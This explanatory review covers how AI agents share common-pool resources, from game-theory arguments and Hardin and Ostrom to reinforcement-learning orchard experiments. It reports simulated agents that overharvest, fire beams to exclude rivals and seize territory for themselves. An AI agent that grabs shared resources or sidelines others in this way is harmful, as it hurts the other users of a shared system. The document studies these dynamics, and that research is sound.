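# Restraint in shared-resource commons among AI agents

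## Why a harm spread across a group invites overuse

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to restrict access to and where whatever one user takes leaves less for the others. The usual examples are fisheries, pastures, forests and groundwater basins. A compute cluster shared by several programs and a web server that answers any request also fit the definition. Some users of these resources are now AI agents, software systems that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal. Researchers have studied when these agents hold back and when they ruin the resource, using simulated orchards and fisheries as well as real machines.

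Most of that work uses one of two kinds of agent. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error, and its training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. It usually starts out knowing nothing about the resource, so any restraint it shows must come from the rewards it received. A language-model agent is a large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) that repeatedly reads a description of a situation and chooses actions. It starts with whatever it learned from its training text about fishing quotas, fairness and greed, and the wording of its instructions can change what it does.

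Many common-pool resources consist of a stock that renews itself. Suppose a lake holds 100 fish and breeding adds 10 a season. A catch of 10 leaves 100 fish for the next season, so 10 is a sustainable yield, meaning an amount that users can take in a period without lowering the stock at the start of the next. The largest such amount has a formula, which matters for the experiments on a shared energy reserve. A catch of 20 leaves 90 fish, which add only about 9, and a second catch of 20 leaves 79. The decline speeds up because fewer fish are left to breed. Overuse means total use above what the resource can renew or, for resources like a server, carry. A server has a fixed capacity in each second, and unused capacity can't be saved for later. Collapse is the point at which the resource no longer recovers, or at which an experiment ends because too little of it is left.

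Overusing a commons is easy to confuse with failing to contribute to a public good. In a public goods game, players pay into a pot that benefits everyone, so each gains by letting others pay. The two situations can have identical payoffs, but the difference matters for testing AI systems because an agent that does nothing is a free rider in a public goods game and fully restrained in a commons. In laboratory experiments, players of repeated public goods games tend to start out more generous than self-interest predicts, while players of common-pool games have started out greedier than it predicts. Both groups then move closer to the prediction. A model's score in one game is therefore weak evidence of how it will score in the other.

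### Eight agents and a shortcut

Take eight agents that share a resource. In every round each agent can stay within its limits or take a shortcut, an action that benefits the agent taking it by shifting a cost onto the group. The shortcut is worth 1 to the taker. It costs the group 4 in lost growth, and the loss falls evenly, 0.5 on each member, the taker included. (In a real fishery the loss would arrive over several seasons. Counting it at once keeps the sums short.)

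If one agent takes and seven hold back, the taker nets 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, each of the others loses 0.5, and the group as a whole loses 3. Suppose the other seven take as well. Their shortcuts lower the eighth agent's payoff by 3.5 whatever it does, so it ends at −3.5 if it holds back and −3 if it takes. Taking is better by 0.5 in either case. But if all eight take, each ends at −3, when each could have had 0 if all had held back. This is a commons dilemma, in which each user gains by taking more but all are worse off if everyone does.

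With eighty agents and the same total harm of 4 per shortcut, each shortcut costs each member only 0.05, so a lone taker nets +0.95. If everyone takes one, each agent suffers eighty harms of 0.05, which add up to 4, and ends at −3, as before. But each agent now gains nearly twice as much from taking a shortcut. A harm spread across a group so that each member bears only a small part is called a diffuse harm.

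A smaller group removes the temptation. With four agents, each would bear a harm of 1 and a taker would break even. With two, a taker would lose 1 and avoid the shortcut out of self-interest. The dilemma arises only when the total harm is larger than the gain and the taker's share of the harm is smaller than the gain. The effect of group size also depends on what stays fixed as the group grows. If each shortcut harmed every member by 0.5 regardless of group size, the temptation would stay at 0.5 with eighty agents, but the total harm of one shortcut would rise to 40. An experimenter who adds agents therefore also changes the harm per member, the total harm, or both, and readers can't tell which unless the experimenter says how the resource scales.

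### When repetition sustains restraint

Under these payoffs, agents that meet only once have no reason to hold back, but agents that meet again may have one. In a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger, all agents hold back until one takes, and from the next round on they all take permanently. The threat is believable because once everyone else is taking, each agent does better by taking too.

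Let δ be the weight an agent puts on the next round relative to the present one, from 0 (it does not count) to 1 (it counts in full). In a group of eight, an agent that takes now gains 0.5 once and then loses 3 in every later round. The weighted losses are 3δ + 3δ² + 3δ³ + …, which sum to 3δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as taking when this sum is at least 0.5, which requires δ ≥ 1/7. For a net gain g, the threshold is g/(g + 3), so with eighty agents, where g = 0.95, it rises to about 0.24.

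Both thresholds are low, and the second is only slightly higher than the first. Even a group of a million would need only a quarter. By this argument alone, large groups would be nearly as safe as small ones.

The argument that future rounds encourage restraint has two weak points, one of which is the end of the game. If all the agents know which round is the last, none of them has a future reason to hold back in that round, so they all overuse the resource. Restraint in the round before then protects nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. The discount factor δ also has to include the chance that there is a next round. A software agent that shuts down for good when its task is finished therefore has a δ of zero in its final round, however patient its designers are.

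The other weak point is that an agent whose shortcut goes unseen keeps its gain and triggers no response. If the others notice a single shortcut with probability q, the threatened loss shrinks to q × 3δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 1/2 that is 3q, so deterring a shortcut requires a q of at least 0.17 among eight agents and about 0.32 among eighty. The larger group needs roughly twice the chance of detection, even though each shortcut leaves a much fainter trace.

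A harm is harder to notice when it is spread across more members, and how much harder depends on how much their incomes normally vary. Suppose each member's income typically varies by about 0.2 a round because of things like weather. A drop of 0.5 is two and a half times the usual variation, so members will wonder what happened. A drop of 0.05 is a quarter of it, and no single member could tell it from an ordinary bad round. Pooling their reports helps if the variations are independent, because the combined income of all eighty members falls by 4, while the total typically varies by only about 1.8. If bad weather hits everyone at once, the total varies by 16, and members can't distinguish a fall of 4 from the usual variation.

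The "folk theorems" of game theory show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any reasonable outcome in a repeated game, including mutual restraint. In most models, this holds even when players see each other's moves imperfectly. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) argues that these results are much weaker in large groups, where the signals players see may barely change when any one player changes its action. If so, play in every round has to be close to an equilibrium of the one-round game, and in the worked example the only such equilibrium is for everyone to take.

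*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) ties the limit on cooperation to the ratio (1 − δ)N/K, where δ is the players' discount factor, N is the number of players, and K measures how much information the signals carry about their actions. When the ratio grows without bound, players can do no better than near-shortsighted play allows. When it shrinks to zero fast enough (the proof requires an extra factor of log N), cooperation is possible, and random auditing, in which every player faces the same chance of inspection in every period, is enough to support it. If a group grows from eight to eighty with no better monitoring, 1 − δ has to fall tenfold to keep the ratio constant, for instance through a rise in δ from 0.9 to 0.99. The later version of the paper (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) states that cooperation is impossible if the information that monitoring can carry about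 each player is much smaller than the rate at which players discount the future.

This theory concerns very large groups, and experiments have not settled how small a group it applies to. Martinez Martinez and Normann, who study repeated dilemmas in groups of up to nine people, point out that most earlier experiments on group size used games with a fixed end, where future rounds give players the least reason to cooperate regardless of group size.

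### A sanction aimed at the taker

*Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* examines a case where users can see the stock but not each other's use. When the stock falls below the cooperative level, they can infer that someone cheated but not who, so any punishment has to fall on the whole group.

Punishing the whole group works poorly when the group is large. Suppose each agent, through error or bad design, has a 1 per cent chance of taking in any round. Eight agents get through a round without a violation 92 per cent of the time, but eighty do so only 45 per cent of the time. A grim trigger among eighty agents would probably go off in the first round and ruin everybody because of one faulty member. In separate work on large populations that contain some defectors, Sugaya and Wolitzky make the general point that cooperation requires a way to hurt defectors more than everyone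 else. Otherwise, rational players do better by defecting too.

A sanction can deter overuse by imposing a loss F on the taker alone, with probability p. Taking then brings a gain of g and an average loss of pF, so the sanction deters when pF exceeds g. If a monitor inspects one randomly chosen agent each round and never errs, the sanction needed grows with the group. With eight agents, p = 1/8 and g = 0.5, so F must exceed 4. With eighty agents, p = 1/80 and g = 0.95, so F must exceed 76.

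Monitoring errors raise the required fine further. If the monitor also fines restrained agents with probability e, they face an expected fine of eF, and the condition for deterrence becomes (p − e)F > g. With p at 1/4 and e at 1/8, the fine needed to deter one of eight agents doubles from 2 to 4.

Unlike the grim trigger, a sanction of this kind works at δ = 0, on an agent with no future in the group, provided the agent has something to lose and the penalty reaches it early enough to affect its choice. *Evolution of public cooperation in a monitored society with implicated punishment* (2015) reports simulations in which, as expected, raising either the probability of monitoring or the fine raised the average level of cooperation. Cooperation was highest in small and large groups and lowest in between, so increasing group size does not reduce cooperation in every model.

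Enforcing limits on use adds a public goods problem to the commons dilemma, because a member who monitors and fines others bears the burden alone while the whole group benefits.

### Hardin's argument and Ostrom's reply

The best-known statement of the dilemma is ecologist Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, a gain of nearly +1, but shares the harm from overgrazing with all the other herdsmen, so he bears only a fraction of −1. He therefore keeps adding animals, and so does everyone else. Taken literally, those figures describe an animal that harms the group exactly as much as it benefits its owner. The tragedy requires the total harm to exceed the gain, as in the worked example, where the harm is 4 and the gain is 1. Pollution follows the same logic, except that users put something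 into the commons instead of taking something out.

Hardin's main subject was human population, and his conclusion that society must give up the freedom to breed has drawn heavy criticism. His reasons for distrusting appeals to conscience don't depend on that conclusion. He argued that when people are asked to hold back for the common good, some will and others will not. Those who don't hold back do better and leave more successors, so over time the appeal makes conscience rarer. He meant inheritance in a broad sense that included upbringing, and the argument applies uncomfortably well to reinforcement learning, which is designed to make behaviour that earns more reward more frequent. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". His examples were taxes and parking meters; a meter leaves drivers free to stay but makes staying expensive. He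 recognised that the enforcers would need oversight too.

The weak point in Hardin's argument is the assumption that a commons is "open to all". Historical commons often had rules about who could graze what, and Hardin later said he should have written of the unregulated commons. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics, based her reply on such cases. She and her colleagues screened over 500 case studies of shared resources and coded the few that recorded enough detail, including 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Thirty-three of the fishing groups had informal rules about who could fish where and how. Of the 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well. None of the groups in the collection used a grim trigger, which much of the theory relies on.

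Ostrom first looked for specific rules that separated success from failure, and gave up, because the rules varied too much from place to place. What the long-lived systems shared was more general, and she called these regularities design principles. There are eight. A published table, *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, gives the wording of three that bear directly on the sums above:

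- Monitoring: those who check the resource and its users are users themselves, or are at least partly accountable to them.
- Graduated sanctions: penalties for breaking a rule depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. Ostrom's own later wording has them start very low and grow with repeated violations.
- Collective choice: most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.

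Monitoring by users raises p, the chance of being caught, with little extra effort, since the farmer waiting for water is already watching the farmer who has it. Graduated sanctions start with a fine F so small that the expected penalty, pF, is less than the gain from overuse. They make more sense where monitors make mistakes, and where most users will comply as long as they trust that others do.

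The case for letting users choose the rules has some experimental support. Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner had eight people divide tokens between a safe investment and a common pool. Self-interest predicted 64 tokens in the pool, a total of 36 would have earned the players considerably more, and players who could not talk put in even more than 64. Talking face to face raised returns a great deal, although nothing bound anyone to a promise. When players could pay to fine one another but had not talked, they fined so freely that net returns fell. Groups that talked and then adopted a sanctioning system of their own reached 90 per cent of the best possible return, fines deducted. (Groups that chose to adopt one may have been the more cooperative groups to begin with.)

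A field experiment in Colombia supports the same conclusion. Villagers under an outside rule, with a 1-in-16 chance of inspection each round, took more from a simulated forest than villagers who had no rule and could talk to each other. At those odds, a fine deters only if it is more than sixteen times the gain, so the rule may have been too weak to deter anyone and may still have displaced goodwill because it was official.

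Ostrom found that the pessimistic prediction held up well where people did not know one another and could not communicate. A later review of over 100 studies found that about two-thirds supported the design principles. She and Hardin agreed about penalties, which nearly all her successful groups used in some form, but disagreed about whether people inside a commons can change its rules. The villagers she studied could, and they had met for years and expected to go on meeting. Whether a group of AI agents has anything comparable depends on how someone sets it up.

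### Three sources of restraint

Restraint means taking less than the amount that would benefit the agent most at that moment. At least three things can produce it, and they look the same in a log of harvests.

An agent may hold back out of concern for its own future, because it will need the resource later or because the others will stop holding back if it does. The grim trigger relies on this concern, since it singles nobody out and deters an agent only through what that agent would lose. Such restraint should fade when the agent learns that the round is its last, or when the damage will fall on somebody else.

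An agent may follow a norm, a shared expectation about acceptable use that group members follow or enforce. An agent that actually follows the norm can still restrain itself in the last round or in a round no one is watching. Hardin's worry applies in full, because the agent gives up a gain that less scrupulous agents collect.

The agent may instead hold back because it takes an expected penalty into account. This restraint should disappear without an inspector, even if the agent has a long future in the group.

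The three reasons for restraint occur together in real groups. A norm enforced by fines, for example, is also a threat. Experimenters can separate the reasons by changing one condition at a time: who bears the harm, whether the agents can see each other's use, whether anyone can penalise overuse, and whether the agents live with the later damage. It also matters whether somebody has told the agents the sustainable amount, because an agent that copies a number from its instructions, or miscounts the fish, can show perfect restraint for none of these reasons.

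## Learning agents harvesting a shared orchard

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) placed twelve reinforcement-learning agents in a simulated orchard to test whether reward alone can teach restraint. Other researchers have since built several versions of the orchard, and their results have not always matched the original results.

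### The orchard and its rules

The orchard is a grid of squares on which apples grow in patches. At each step an agent can move one square in any direction, turn, stand still, or fire a "time-out beam" at whoever is in front of it. It earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects and no other reward. An agent can see up to 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. It sees itself as blue and every other agent as red, so it can't later recognise a rival it saw collecting an apple.

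An apple can grow back where an agent has eaten one. The chance of this in any step depends on how many apples remain within two squares of the empty spot:

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no regrowth |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

Picking an apple from a dense patch therefore has almost no effect on regrowth. But a drop from five neighbouring apples to four cuts the regrowth rate in half, and a drop from three to two cuts it by four-fifths. Once the last apple is gone, no spot in the patch can regrow an apple until the orchard resets at the end of the 1,000-step episode.

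If a patch has one apple left and ten empty spots within reach of it, and each spot has a 1 per cent chance of regrowth per step, a new apple should appear in about ten steps, after which growth speeds up. An agent with the patch to itself does well to wait, but if rivals are nearby, one of them will probably take the apple, in which case waiting earns the agent nothing and the patch dies anyway.

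The beam removes an agent from the game for 25 steps. Neither agent gains or loses reward directly, but the removed agent can't collect apples, and the one that fired spent time aiming when it could have been harvesting.

Overuse harms every agent that harvests in the area, including the one that caused it. Nobody tells the agents the sustainable yield. They can see each other's use only within their field of view, and they can use the beam to penalize overuse. They live with the damage until the reset, but they discount future rewards. With the default discount factor of 0.99 per step, an apple 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of an apple now, and one 500 steps away counts for less than 1 per cent. This discounting doesn't rule out restraint, since an agent alone on a small map learned to harvest efficiently without exhausting the apples.

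An individual agent's reward says little about the state of the group, so Perolat and colleagues followed four measures:

- Efficiency is the total reward of all agents divided by the number of steps.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. For N agents with rewards Rᵢ, it is 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N ΣᵢRᵢ). It equals 1 if all twelve agents earn the same and 1/12 if one agent earns everything.
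- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples. An even harvest over 1,000 steps scores about 500, while a group that strips the orchard at a steady rate in the first 200 steps scores about 100.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play, as opposed to serving a time-out. Its maximum is twelve.

The sustainability measure records when agents ate apples, not how many they left or why, so agents too unskilled to find apples quickly can score as well as agents that deliberately leave some uneaten.

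### From clumsy abundance to depletion and recovery

In the first phase of learning, which lasted about 900 episodes on a large open map, the agents were too clumsy to strip the orchard. They were deep Q-networks (DQNs), neural networks that estimate how much future reward each action will bring and usually pick the action with the highest estimate. Their training schedule started with entirely random actions and gradually reduced the random share to 10 per cent, so early on they mostly wandered and ate whatever apples they came across. This left enough apples for the orchard to regrow, and total reward was close to the highest it would ever reach. The agents also found no benefit in the beam and soon stopped firing it.

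As the agents learned to head for dense patches, they became so good at harvesting that from about episode 900 they stripped the orchard in every episode. Every agent was earning less despite having become more skilled. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random, and in one recorded episode the last apple was gone about halfway through.

The recovery began around episode 1,500 and came with fighting. Agents learned that when apples were scarce, hitting another agent with the beam left more for themselves. They then used the beam even as apples became more plentiful. Peace declined steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels.

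Time-outs slow the harvest because they reduce the number of agents collecting apples. If each of twelve agents spent 25 of every 100 steps out of the game, only nine would be harvesting at a time, on average. When Perolat and colleagues repeated the experiment without the beam, the agents often exhausted the orchard before the end of the episode. Their final sustainability score was considerably lower than that of agents with the beam, so much of the recovery depended on the ability to remove rivals.

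In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents had the beam. That agent settled in a small part of the map, drove the others out and kept a healthy stock of apples there. The other eleven generally depleted the rest of the map, and the agent with the beam collected more than they did. When all agents had the beam, walls made territory easier to hold, and rewards were more unequal on maps whose regions had a single entrance. On one such map, the first agent to learn to keep others out lost its lead over time, but on another, where apples grew faster in one region, the other agents never caught up.

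Only some of this counts as restraint. An agent serving a time-out takes nothing because it can't. An agent holding a territory leaves apples it could eat immediately, but it saves them for its own later harvest rather than for the group, much like the single agent on the small map. It has turned part of a common-pool resource into private property, which removes the dilemma inside the boundary and leaves everyone else to crowd the remainder. The beam isn't clearly a sanction here either, because the agents learned to use it on competitors for apples whether or not those competitors had overharvested.

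Agents also excluded one another more than was good for the group. Perolat and colleagues simulated groups with different mixes of agents and found that, late in training, an agent earned more by using a policy that fired the beam, whatever the others did. But the average reward was highest when seven agents used policies that did not fire it.

### The same dilemma with a different algorithm

The recovery in the orchard has proved hard to reproduce with newer training methods. Many researchers now use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which directly adjusts the probabilities of actions in small steps, using experience from the agents' current behaviour. A DQN also learns from older, stored experience.

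*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained PPO agents on three orchard maps. On the open map, agents that each received only their own reward ended with an average return of 67 and left an average of 0.91 apples on the map. Agents that all received the group's total reward reached 420 and left 23.68 apples. PPO can thus learn to spare apples when the reward makes it worthwhile.

Agents trained on their own reward still did poorly when they could defend territory. On a map with two rooms, each with a single entrance that an agent could defend with a beam, they earned 71, while agents trained on a shared reward earned 338. This differs from the 2017 result, though the maps and fields of view differ too. Guo and colleagues also tried intermediate rewards, in which an agent received partial credit for apples that others collected. When another agent's apple was worth a quarter as much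 as its own, the return rose only from 67 to 70 on the open map, but from 71 to 191 on the map with rooms. When it was worth half as much, the return on the open map was 283.

In the open orchard, an agent's best choice depends on what the others do, unlike in the worked example with eight agents, where an agent always does better by taking. Guo and colleagues mixed agents trained on the shared reward with agents trained on their own reward, and found that an agent surrounded by cooperators also did better by cooperating. But a single defector hurt the others badly, because it ate the last apple in each patch, and once some agents defected, the rest did better by defecting too. Agents can therefore get stuck in overuse even where mutual restraint would last if they reached it.

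Training agents on a shared reward prepares them poorly for encounters with agents that don't cooperate. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes a test with five copies of a trained agent and two exploiters. PPO agents trained on summed rewards lost their apple bushes sooner than agents trained with advantage alignment, a method that accounts for how other learners will respond. The comparison is qualitative and uses the best agent from ten training runs for each method.

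*Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between DQN and PPO. The PPO agents, each rewarded for its own apples, consistently depleted the orchard and never recovered, even with longer training or different training settings. A DQN run reproduced the recovery reported in 2017, but needed many more steps to reach stable behaviour.

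The researchers then replaced the reward for apples with a learned one. Five agents played complete episodes, and a program scored each episode on a group measure such as efficiency. A neural network, the reward model, took each agent's observations and actions as input and assigned a number to every action. The researchers trained it on pairs of episodes. If the numbers in episode x added up to sₓ and those in episode y to s_y, the model's probability that x was the better episode was exp(sₓ) / (exp(sₓ) + exp(s_y)). This probability is 73 per cent when sₓ is larger by 1 and 88 per cent when it is larger by 2. Training pushed these probabilities towards the actual rankings, so the model assigned lower numbers to actions common in bad episodes. The agents then learned with PPO from the model's numbers, without seeing the group score or receiving any reward directly from apples.

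With this reward the agents escaped depletion. The reward model also learned something about regrowth that nobody had programmed into it. The version that compared whole episodes gave a lower reward for eating an apple with no neighbours than for eating one with apples on all four sides. The differences between the conditions were statistically significant (p < 0.001). A second version, which learned from one agent's record at a time, showed no significant difference of this kind, yet its agents also escaped depletion. Giving a lower reward for isolated apples is therefore one way to sustain the orchard under PPO, but the experiment doesn't show that it is necessary.

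Whether these agents show restraint depends on which payoff one counts. They eat fewer scarce apples than would maximize their immediate harvest, but they are no longer rewarded for apples themselves. The concern for the group comes from whoever chose the score. Agents in the second version became steadily less equal when the score was efficiency alone, but stayed roughly equal when it was efficiency multiplied by equality. The results for the learned reward come from five runs in one environment, where a program ranked episodes without the errors human judges would make.

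Caftory and colleagues suggest that PPO gets stuck because it learns from current behaviour. Once all the agents are greedy, they experience only stripped orchards and get no evidence that sparing apples helps. A store of older episodes would keep some examples of fuller orchards. This is plausible, but nobody in these studies tested it by changing only the store of experience. DQN agents in the 2017 orchard also continued to take random actions 10 per cent of the time, which might have helped them discover uses for the beam. A difference in patience is a less likely cause, since Caftory's PPO agents had the same discount factor of 0.99.

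In *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of multi-agent test environments, self-interested agents trained with a different algorithm also harvested unsustainably, including those that had learned never to fire the beam. This supports the idea that recovery is not the normal outcome. The evidence against assuming that selfish learners will eventually stop overharvesting is now fairly strong, but the evidence that DQN makes the difference is weaker, because the 2026 replication was a single run.

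### Exploration and the loss of cooperation

Learning agents need to explore by sometimes trying actions that don't currently look best. In the orchard, random behaviour early on accidentally protected the apples. Weng and Lee (2026) found in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that exploration during training can also leave agents less cooperative afterwards.

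Their game contains no renewable resource. Nine hundred agents sit on a 30-by-30 grid, and in each step every agent either cooperates with its four neighbours or defects against them. Two cooperators each get 1, and two defectors each get 0. A defector facing a cooperator gets 1 + D, and the cooperator gets −D, so a larger D makes the payoffs harsher. These payoffs never change. Defection hurts the neighbours in that step, but there is no shared stock that cooperation could preserve for later harvests.

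All 900 agents shared one DQN and learned from a common pool of experience. A "temperature" controlled how random their choices were, and it fell during 95,000 training steps. Weng and Lee then switched learning off and measured the share of cooperative actions over 5,000 steps, averaging 30 runs with different random seeds for each setting. Cooperation fell steadily as either exploration or payoff harshness rose, and was lowest when both were high. The result held on grids of up to 2,500 agents.

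The network's estimates remained stable, but at D = 0.25 the estimated difference in value between cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero as exploration rose. Weng and Lee attribute this to training one network on the experience of hundreds of agents whose behaviour kept changing. Four cooperating neighbours might reflect lasting cooperation at one point in training and random noise at another, and the agents saw only their own and their neighbours' last actions. When the researchers added both the temperature and training progress to what the agents saw, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased.

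Splitting the agents into ten groups of 90, each with its own network, was a less convincing remedy. The harshness at which cooperation broke down stopped falling at high exploration and partly recovered. However, Weng and Lee used a lower threshold for breakdown in these groups, 15 per cent cooperation instead of the 55 per cent used for the single network, because the groups cooperated much less to begin with.

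By contrast, exploration promoted cooperation in a game with a changing environment. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed two agents that learn separately. In the prosperous state, an agent that cooperates loses 1 and gives the other 5. If either defects, the environment degrades and both earn nothing until it recovers, which has a 5 per cent chance of happening in each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, lasting mutual cooperation is worth 40 to each agent, while defecting once and cooperating from then on is worth about 16. But an agent that cooperates with a partner that always defects only loses 1, so agents that start out inclined to defect stay that way.

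Exploration weakens such habits. In the model, an agent's preference for an action fades at a rate η unless the action's current value renews it. At η = 0.5, about half of all starting points led to cooperation. At η = 1.5, cooperation emerged from every starting point where both actions had some chance of being chosen, because agents that occasionally cooperated kept the environment prosperous for longer and so learned the value of cooperation. At higher values of η, exploration also weakened the preference for cooperation.

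These findings are compatible because the two games differ in most respects that matter. In Weng and Lee's game, agents share a network, and the payoffs give cooperation no effect on the future environment. Geng and colleagues studied agents that learn separately from accurate estimates, in an environment that rewards continued cooperation. The second game is closer to the orchard but more forgiving, since its degraded state recovers whatever the agents do. In the orchard, exploration can't revive a stripped patch, and agents get another chance to learn only because the experimenters reset the trees.

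## Learning agents that punish overuse

In the 2017 orchard, agents learned to fire their beams at competitors whether or not those competitors had overharvested. Researchers, most of them at DeepMind, have since tried to give learning agents a reason to punish misconduct by changing what the agents are rewarded for.

### Envy and guilt in the orchard

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula that economists use to explain how people behave in bargaining and public goods experiments. Agent i, in a group of N agents with rewards r₁ to r_N, gets the utility

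Uᵢ = rᵢ − [αᵢ/(N − 1)] Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(N − 1)] Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over the other agents. The first term is the agent's own reward. The second subtracts something for every agent that is ahead of it, and the third for every agent that is behind it. The two dislikes correspond roughly to envy and guilt, and α and β set their strength. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α at 5 and β at 0.05.

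The formula assumes that all agents receive rewards at the same time. In an orchard, two agents that eat apples at the same rate rarely eat one in the same step, so a step-by-step comparison would constantly register inequality. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals, eⱼ(t) = γλeⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t), where γ is the discount factor and λ controls how fast old rewards fade. Every agent could see every other agent's running total at every step, which is much more than the 2017 agents knew about each other and more than most fishers know about other boats.

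The orchard, called *Harvest*, worked much as before, but with five agents. Overuse still hurt all of them, nobody told them the sustainable yield, and the damage lasted until the reset. The main change was to the beam, which now imposed a fine. A hit reduced the target's reward by 50 and the firing agent's by 1, while a miss had no penalty.

In groups of five, agents without envy or guilt overharvested. Giving all five guilt improved the outcome slightly. Envy improved it much more, even when only one agent had it, because that agent fined those that took too much, and the group's harvest became sustainable.

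The formula shows why an envious agent would pay to fine somebody. Suppose its running total is 0, one rival has 10, and the other three have 0. With α at 5, envy costs it 5/4 × 10 = 12.5 in that step. If it fines the rival, the rival drops to −40 and the agent itself to −1. It is now 1 behind each of the other three, which costs it 3.75, and it has paid 1 for the fine. Its loss has shrunk from 12.5 to 4.75, although the group has just lost 51. (This leaves out guilt and the fading of old rewards.)

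Fines also help because they arrive almost at once. The damage from stripping a patch builds up over hundreds of steps, so a learning algorithm has trouble connecting it to the picking that caused it. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy signal, effective policing no longer developed. They think guilt did so little in the orchard because it is a noisy signal there. Who is ahead depends on the exact layout of the apples, which changes quickly.

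The results were reversed in *Cleanup*, a public goods game in which apples grow only if some agents leave the field to clean a river. Guilt worked well, with two agents in five doing most of the cleaning, while envy did not help. A fine can discourage an agent from eating, but it does not make cleaning more attractive.

Envy is a crude basis for enforcement because it responds to income, so a skilful agent that harvested carefully and came out ahead would be as tempting a target as one that stripped a patch. Hughes and colleagues suggest two reasons why overharvesters might still get hit more often: keeping out of an enforcer's way may itself mean harvesting less, and fear of retaliation gives enforcers a reason not to hit each other. Their mathematical argument for envy assumes this targeting.

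They also concede that the fines used up huge amounts of reward, so the group's final earnings greatly understate how many apples it ate. Fines also reduced the earnings of Ostrom's laboratory players when they could fine each other but had not talked.

### Altruism without fines

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, compared inequity aversion with a different addition to the reward. The paper appeared online in July 2026, but it has a 2022 conference reference and uses methods from that period for comparison.

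For two agents, the new utility is

u = (wRₛ^ρ + (1 − w)Rₒ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Rₛ is the agent's own return, Rₒ is the other's, and w is the weight on its own. These are future returns, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a gap to open before it reacts. At ρ = 1 the formula is a plain weighted average. Lower values of ρ make an unequal split worth less.

In *Harvest*, Wei and colleagues set w to 0.3 and ρ to 0.6. An agent's utility is then 10 if both agents get 10, 2.7 if it takes all 20 for itself, and 11.0 if the other agent gets all 20. These settings make the agent more altruistic than fair, because it would rather give everything away than share equally.

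Two agents trained together under each scheme, with these results at the end:

| What the agents were rewarded for | Total reward per step | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| The pair's average reward | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Their own reward only | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Own reward with inequity aversion | 0.43 | 0.93 |

The altruistic pair collected apples at a nearly constant rate through the episode. The selfish and inequity-averse pairs slowed as the apples ran out, and left hardly any on the map.

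Inequity aversion did worse here than plain selfishness, but the comparison is too weak to overturn the 2018 result. All the methods ran with the same single random seed, the groups had two members instead of five, and the paper gives no values of α and β for the inequity-averse agents. Inequity aversion probably did poorly because envy has no effect when two agents overharvest equally. The last column shows that the selfish agents earned almost exactly the same as each other, so they were stripping the orchard at equal speed. Wei and colleagues make the related point that equality comes easily in *Harvest*.

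Nearly all the benefit came from altruism. In pairs, the overharvesting returned as w rose. In groups of five, varying ρ between 1 and −1 made no significant difference, and an extreme value of −10 helped but did not fully prevent the decline. These groups used a w of 0.3, which had worked for pairs, so the success may not carry over to larger groups.

Wei and colleagues list their agents' tendency not to punish free riders as a limitation. Guo and colleagues had found that a single defector badly hurt orchard agents trained on a shared reward, and altruistic agents that don't punish are probably also vulnerable to a single defector.

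### Learning what the group punishes

Envy and altruism both require agents to know each other's rewards. An agent's owner may want to keep its reward private, and a human in the same environment couldn't publish one. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) introduces an agent that needs only a record of who punished whom.

1. An agent has an opportunity to sanction whenever its beam is ready and another agent is in range. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval.
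2. A public record stores each opportunity, with the image that the agent saw beforehand and whether it fired. Every agent can learn from the whole record.
3. Each agent trains its own classifier, a neural network that takes one of these images and estimates the probability Ψ that an agent seeing it would fire.
4. When the agent itself fires, it receives a bonus of α if its classifier had put that probability at 0.5 or more, and loses β if the estimate was lower. Holding fire brings neither.

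Training adjusts the classifier to minimise its average error over the M recorded opportunities,

L = −(1/M) Σ [z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))]

where c is the image and z is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it didn't. An estimate of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum if a shot follows and 2.3 if none does, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. In the main experiments β was twice α, which made a shot against the group's habits cost more than an approved shot earned.

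Agents receive the bonus in addition to the ordinary reward for food. They also learn to avoid being hit, so the same training produces both enforcement and compliance. An act counts as a transgression only because the group has punished similar acts before, and nothing in the procedure refers to harm.

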